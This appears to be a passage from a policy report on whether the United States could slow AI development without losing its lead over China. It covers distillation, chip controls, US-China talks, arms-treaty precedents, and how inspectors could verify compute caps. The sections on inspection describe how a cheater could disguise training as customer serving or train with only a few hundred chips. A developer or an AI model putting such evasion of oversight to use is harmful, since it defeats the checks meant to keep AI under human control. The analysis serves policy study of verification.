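| Change | American advantage in computing | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation still recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| American companies give up half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months |
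| American companies give up three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | none |
| Chinese companies lose a quarter | 21 times | 14.3 months | 7.8 months |

Without distillation, American companies would therefore lose only a quarter of their lead by giving up half of their computing power. The last column probably overstates how much the cuts would shrink the lead, because Chinese companies would have less to copy from a leader that was only slightly ahead.

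The arithmetic is based on how capabilities grew with computing power when AI did little of the research, so it is less useful for a law that restricts AI-assisted research, such as Amodei's waiting period. If AI has since made American companies much faster, giving up that help could set them back more than the table suggests, especially if Chinese companies kept using AI for research.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would let companies keep building models but make them wait longer before releasing them. Suppose a company finished a model in January and had to release it in September instead of March. Its Chinese rivals would start copying the model six months later, while the company could continue its own work with the model it already had. The gap between the best models on each side might stay the same or widen, although the public would see Chinese models catching up with the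 American models on sale. ChinaTalk expects the American companies to lose some revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

Such a rule would preserve the lead mainly because it wouldn't slow development. It would give outsiders time to test a model before release, but do little about a company losing control of a model it was using privately.

### The case that China would overtake

The contrary view is that the American lead is too small to risk. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese company Z.ai, replied that it wouldn't take that long, according to Hindustan Times' *America's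 new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

The strength of this view depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accuses, credits its Kimi K3 model's gains to a new design.

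The observed gap doesn't show how much copying has narrowed it, because a 13-month advantage reduced by 6.5 months of copying leaves the same 6.5-month gap as a 9-month advantage reduced by 2.5. ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce, but doubts that Chinese companies make up the difference with better algorithms, because American companies can run more experiments and probably have the best researchers.

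A simple calculation shows how much the answer matters. Suppose American companies cut their pace to half while Chinese companies continued at full speed using only their own methods. If China's homegrown capabilities are 13 months behind, they would draw level after t months, where

t − 13 = t/2, so t = 26.

If copying contributes nothing, and Chinese models are therefore only 6.5 months behind, they would catch up in 13 months. American companies would gain half of the catch-up time for safety work, which is 13 months in the first case and 6.5 in the second. Copying would bring Chinese models closer in the meantime but couldn't put them ahead. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can move faster than the boat for a while but never overtakes it.

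China has other strengths, but in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that they would change the result during a slowdown. Although China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, Qian notes that industry uses nearly two-thirds of it and that power is of little use without advanced chips. China also has many excellent researchers, but of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

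Those who want to keep the lead also want to cut off China's access to American chips and models. Anthropic has claimed that cutting off both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker competitors, but events in late 2026 give its claim some support. On 19 November, a new American rule began restricting overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators that already rent to them need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

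Rented computing power makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply, and smuggled chips make up another fifth. By the arithmetic above, losing a quarter of the supply would add only a little over a month to the American lead, much less than ending distillation would. But the effect would vary widely between companies. Moonshot relies heavily on foreign data centres and expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses them, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai's next flagship model was already late, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation.

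Anthropic says its new safeguards have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects them to find workarounds. Some already buy access through resellers abroad. A company can hide its model's reasoning, but customers still have to see the code it writes and the steps it takes. Competitors can train on both and run tests to check whether the code works. Programming skill is therefore especially hard to protect, and a model needs it to help build its successor.

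Chinese chips may eventually fill the gap. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic hardware can sustain long training runs. Alibaba was already training its next models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). But when the Chinese manufacturer CXMT made a type of advanced memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, only a fifth of its output was usable. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives another reason to expect a long delay: only one company, in the Netherlands, has managed to make the most advanced chip-printing machines.

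Qian thinks the greatest obstacle may be psychological. On a visit to Washington, she heard that a larger lead would make people more comfortable with pacing, but nobody could tell her how large was enough. Chinese executives' statements don't help much, because they also vary with circumstances. In January, officials at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up. One analyst suspected they were lobbying Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026).

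### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments were talking about AI but had not agreed to limit its development. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping decided to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on advanced AI, with the next talks due by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after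 an alert.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to the Chinese account reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. These statements could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but neither stops a company from training a more capable model.

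Trump rejected a slowdown in September, two days after Amodei called for one. He explained that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, so the spokesman's response was partly a reaction to China being described as the threat. It doesn't show that China would refuse limits that applied equally to both countries.

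Congress may be easier to persuade than the White House. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged in September that major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. The Democrats then won sweeping victories in the November elections, which improved the chances of such legislation, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, Common Dreams reports. But the measures closest to passing were tighter export controls, which lawmakers were negotiating to add to a defence bill that Congress had to pass by the end of the year.

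Those controls would make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they could make an agreement harder to reach. The November chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A government that believes its rival is trying to keep it permanently behind has less reason to let that rival inspect its data centres. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but it would give up part of the lead the controls were meant to protect.

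### What inspectors would have to find

Inspectors outside a company could check a limit on computing power more easily than they could check most other restrictions. The plan in *AI 2040* relies on sales records and satellite images to trace nearly all the chips.

Finding the chips may be easier than telling what they are used for. In pretraining, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange updates, which creates a recognisable pattern of traffic. A data centre that serves customers handles many separate requests. But companies now do much of their training through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed. Most of the chips are used to generate these attempts, which from outside can look much like serving customers.

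This makes disguise a growing problem. Qian cites an estimate that training after pretraining used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. Inspectors could measure how often chips send updated weights to one another, or repeat a sample of the declared calculations to see whether the results match. Either method would need equipment in the data centre or access to the company's records.

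A waiting period would be even harder to check from abroad, because a company that broke it might use the same chips and as much electricity as one that obeyed. China would have to trust American evaluators or place its own inside American companies, and the United States would face the same choice in China.

### How long arms agreements last

The START treaties show that rivals can inspect each other's nuclear weapons for years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first treaty in 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and, under agreed counting rules, 6,000 warheads. It took effect in December 1994 and expired 15 years later.

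Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011, after 14 months without inspections. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so they took place for only nine of the treaty's 15 years. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired three years later because its terms allowed only one extension.

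The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was much shorter-lived. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and accepted limits on its uranium stockpile and on how far it could enrich uranium. The negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's "breakout time", the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Other countries would then have time to respond if Iran broke the deal.

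Inspections under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked, but they couldn't keep a new American president in a deal he opposed. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump nevertheless withdrew in May 2018, 28 months after the deal took effect, and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium far beyond them. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

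An AI agreement would have some of the same weaknesses and a much shorter breakout time. A country might need only days to switch a large data centre from serving customers to training, because it would already have the chips. The other side would have to notice almost at once and be able to respond. One remedy is to limit the total number of chips as well as their use, so that a country leaving the agreement would first have to build more.

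The incentives also differ from those of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow could limit missiles without giving up a profitable industry, and each kept enough weapons to deter the other. Limits on AI would hold back companies worth trillions of dollars and make voters wait longer for cures and economic growth. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties. But both governments have reasons to fear losing control of AI at home, so they might keep some limits even if they didn't trust each other.

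### When training becomes cheap

Aguirre's caps on computation would need regular tightening even if every government complied, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Researchers can save computation by choosing training data more carefully, or by designing a model so that only the relevant part of it runs on each word. Distillation can also reduce the computation a follower needs, because the follower trains its model to copy answers that took the leader great effort to find.

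Genewein and colleagues use a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³

in five years. If AI-assisted research raised the rate to sixfold, the figure would be

10²⁶ ÷ 6⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10²².

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed during training, a cheat would need roughly the following numbers of chips to finish in 100 days.

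| Years from now | H100 chips needed, with a threefold yearly gain | H100 chips needed, with a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |
| 5 | 120 | 4 |

Inspectors would almost certainly notice 29,000 of these chips in one place, but 120 would fit into about 15 servers, which they might easily overlook. Newer chips are faster, so a cheater would need even fewer of them. If the sixfold rate continued for five years, enforcement would depend on watching individual machines, the kind of surveillance that critics of a long ban fear.

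These figures probably overstate the danger from a small group that cheats. Some improvements help only very large training runs, and others depend on expensive experiments that a slowdown would limit. The group would also need chips to run the model after training it. With 120 chips, it might train one dangerous model, but it could not run the hundreds of thousands of copies that carry out research in *AI 2027*. This limit protects less against misuse, because one copy might be enough to help plan a cyberattack.

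Restricting the publication of new algorithms would slow the decline in the table, but it wouldn't stop independent researchers from finding the same ideas.

### Models that anyone can download

Open models would make a slowdown harder to enforce even if training stayed expensive. Most leading Chinese companies let people download their best models, so Chinese models' lag behind the frontier is a rough guide to how soon a new capability becomes available to everyone. 80,000 Hours estimates the lag at about six and a half months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation might increase it to as much as nine months.

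A slowdown would shrink that lag unless it also covered open models. If the best American models stopped improving, Chinese developers could keep learning from the ones already on sale, and people might be able to download an equally capable model in well under a year. The agreement would therefore have to cap capability at a level society could tolerate in open models, or restrict the release of open models.

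Beijing might accept such restrictions for its own reasons. According to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, Chinese officials had reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending model weights abroad, although Xi was still promoting open models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Chinese leaders would control access to a homegrown model with Mythos's hacking abilities, as the White House did with Mythos. If they did, the two governments would share an interest in keeping such models from criminals.

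### How long it could last

If the United States slowed its AI development to half speed, China could take about one to two years to catch up, depending on how much of China's progress is homegrown. It would take longer if chip controls slowed China's own research, and less time if Chinese companies automated their research while American companies held back. If American development stopped completely, China would catch up in half the time. The United States could therefore keep its lead for a while under the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei proposes, but not through a ten-year unilateral pause.

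A deal with China could last longer if each side could inspect the other's data centres, detect a breach within days and respond without starting a war. Through changes of leadership and crises over Taiwan, both governments would also need to keep believing that the deal served their interests. Judging by the nuclear agreements, such a deal might last about two to fifteen years. The upper end would be hard to reach with a fixed limit, because training needs fewer chips over time, and after three to five years a dangerous model might need only a few hundred or fewer.

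A slowly rising ceiling on AI development would be easier to maintain than a permanent halt. As the ceiling rose, more of the models that small-scale violators could train would already be permitted, and defenders would have stronger systems to use against violators. But this would work only while researchers could make each new level of AI safe. If they couldn't, governments would have to stop raising the ceiling, and enforcement would then become harder every year.
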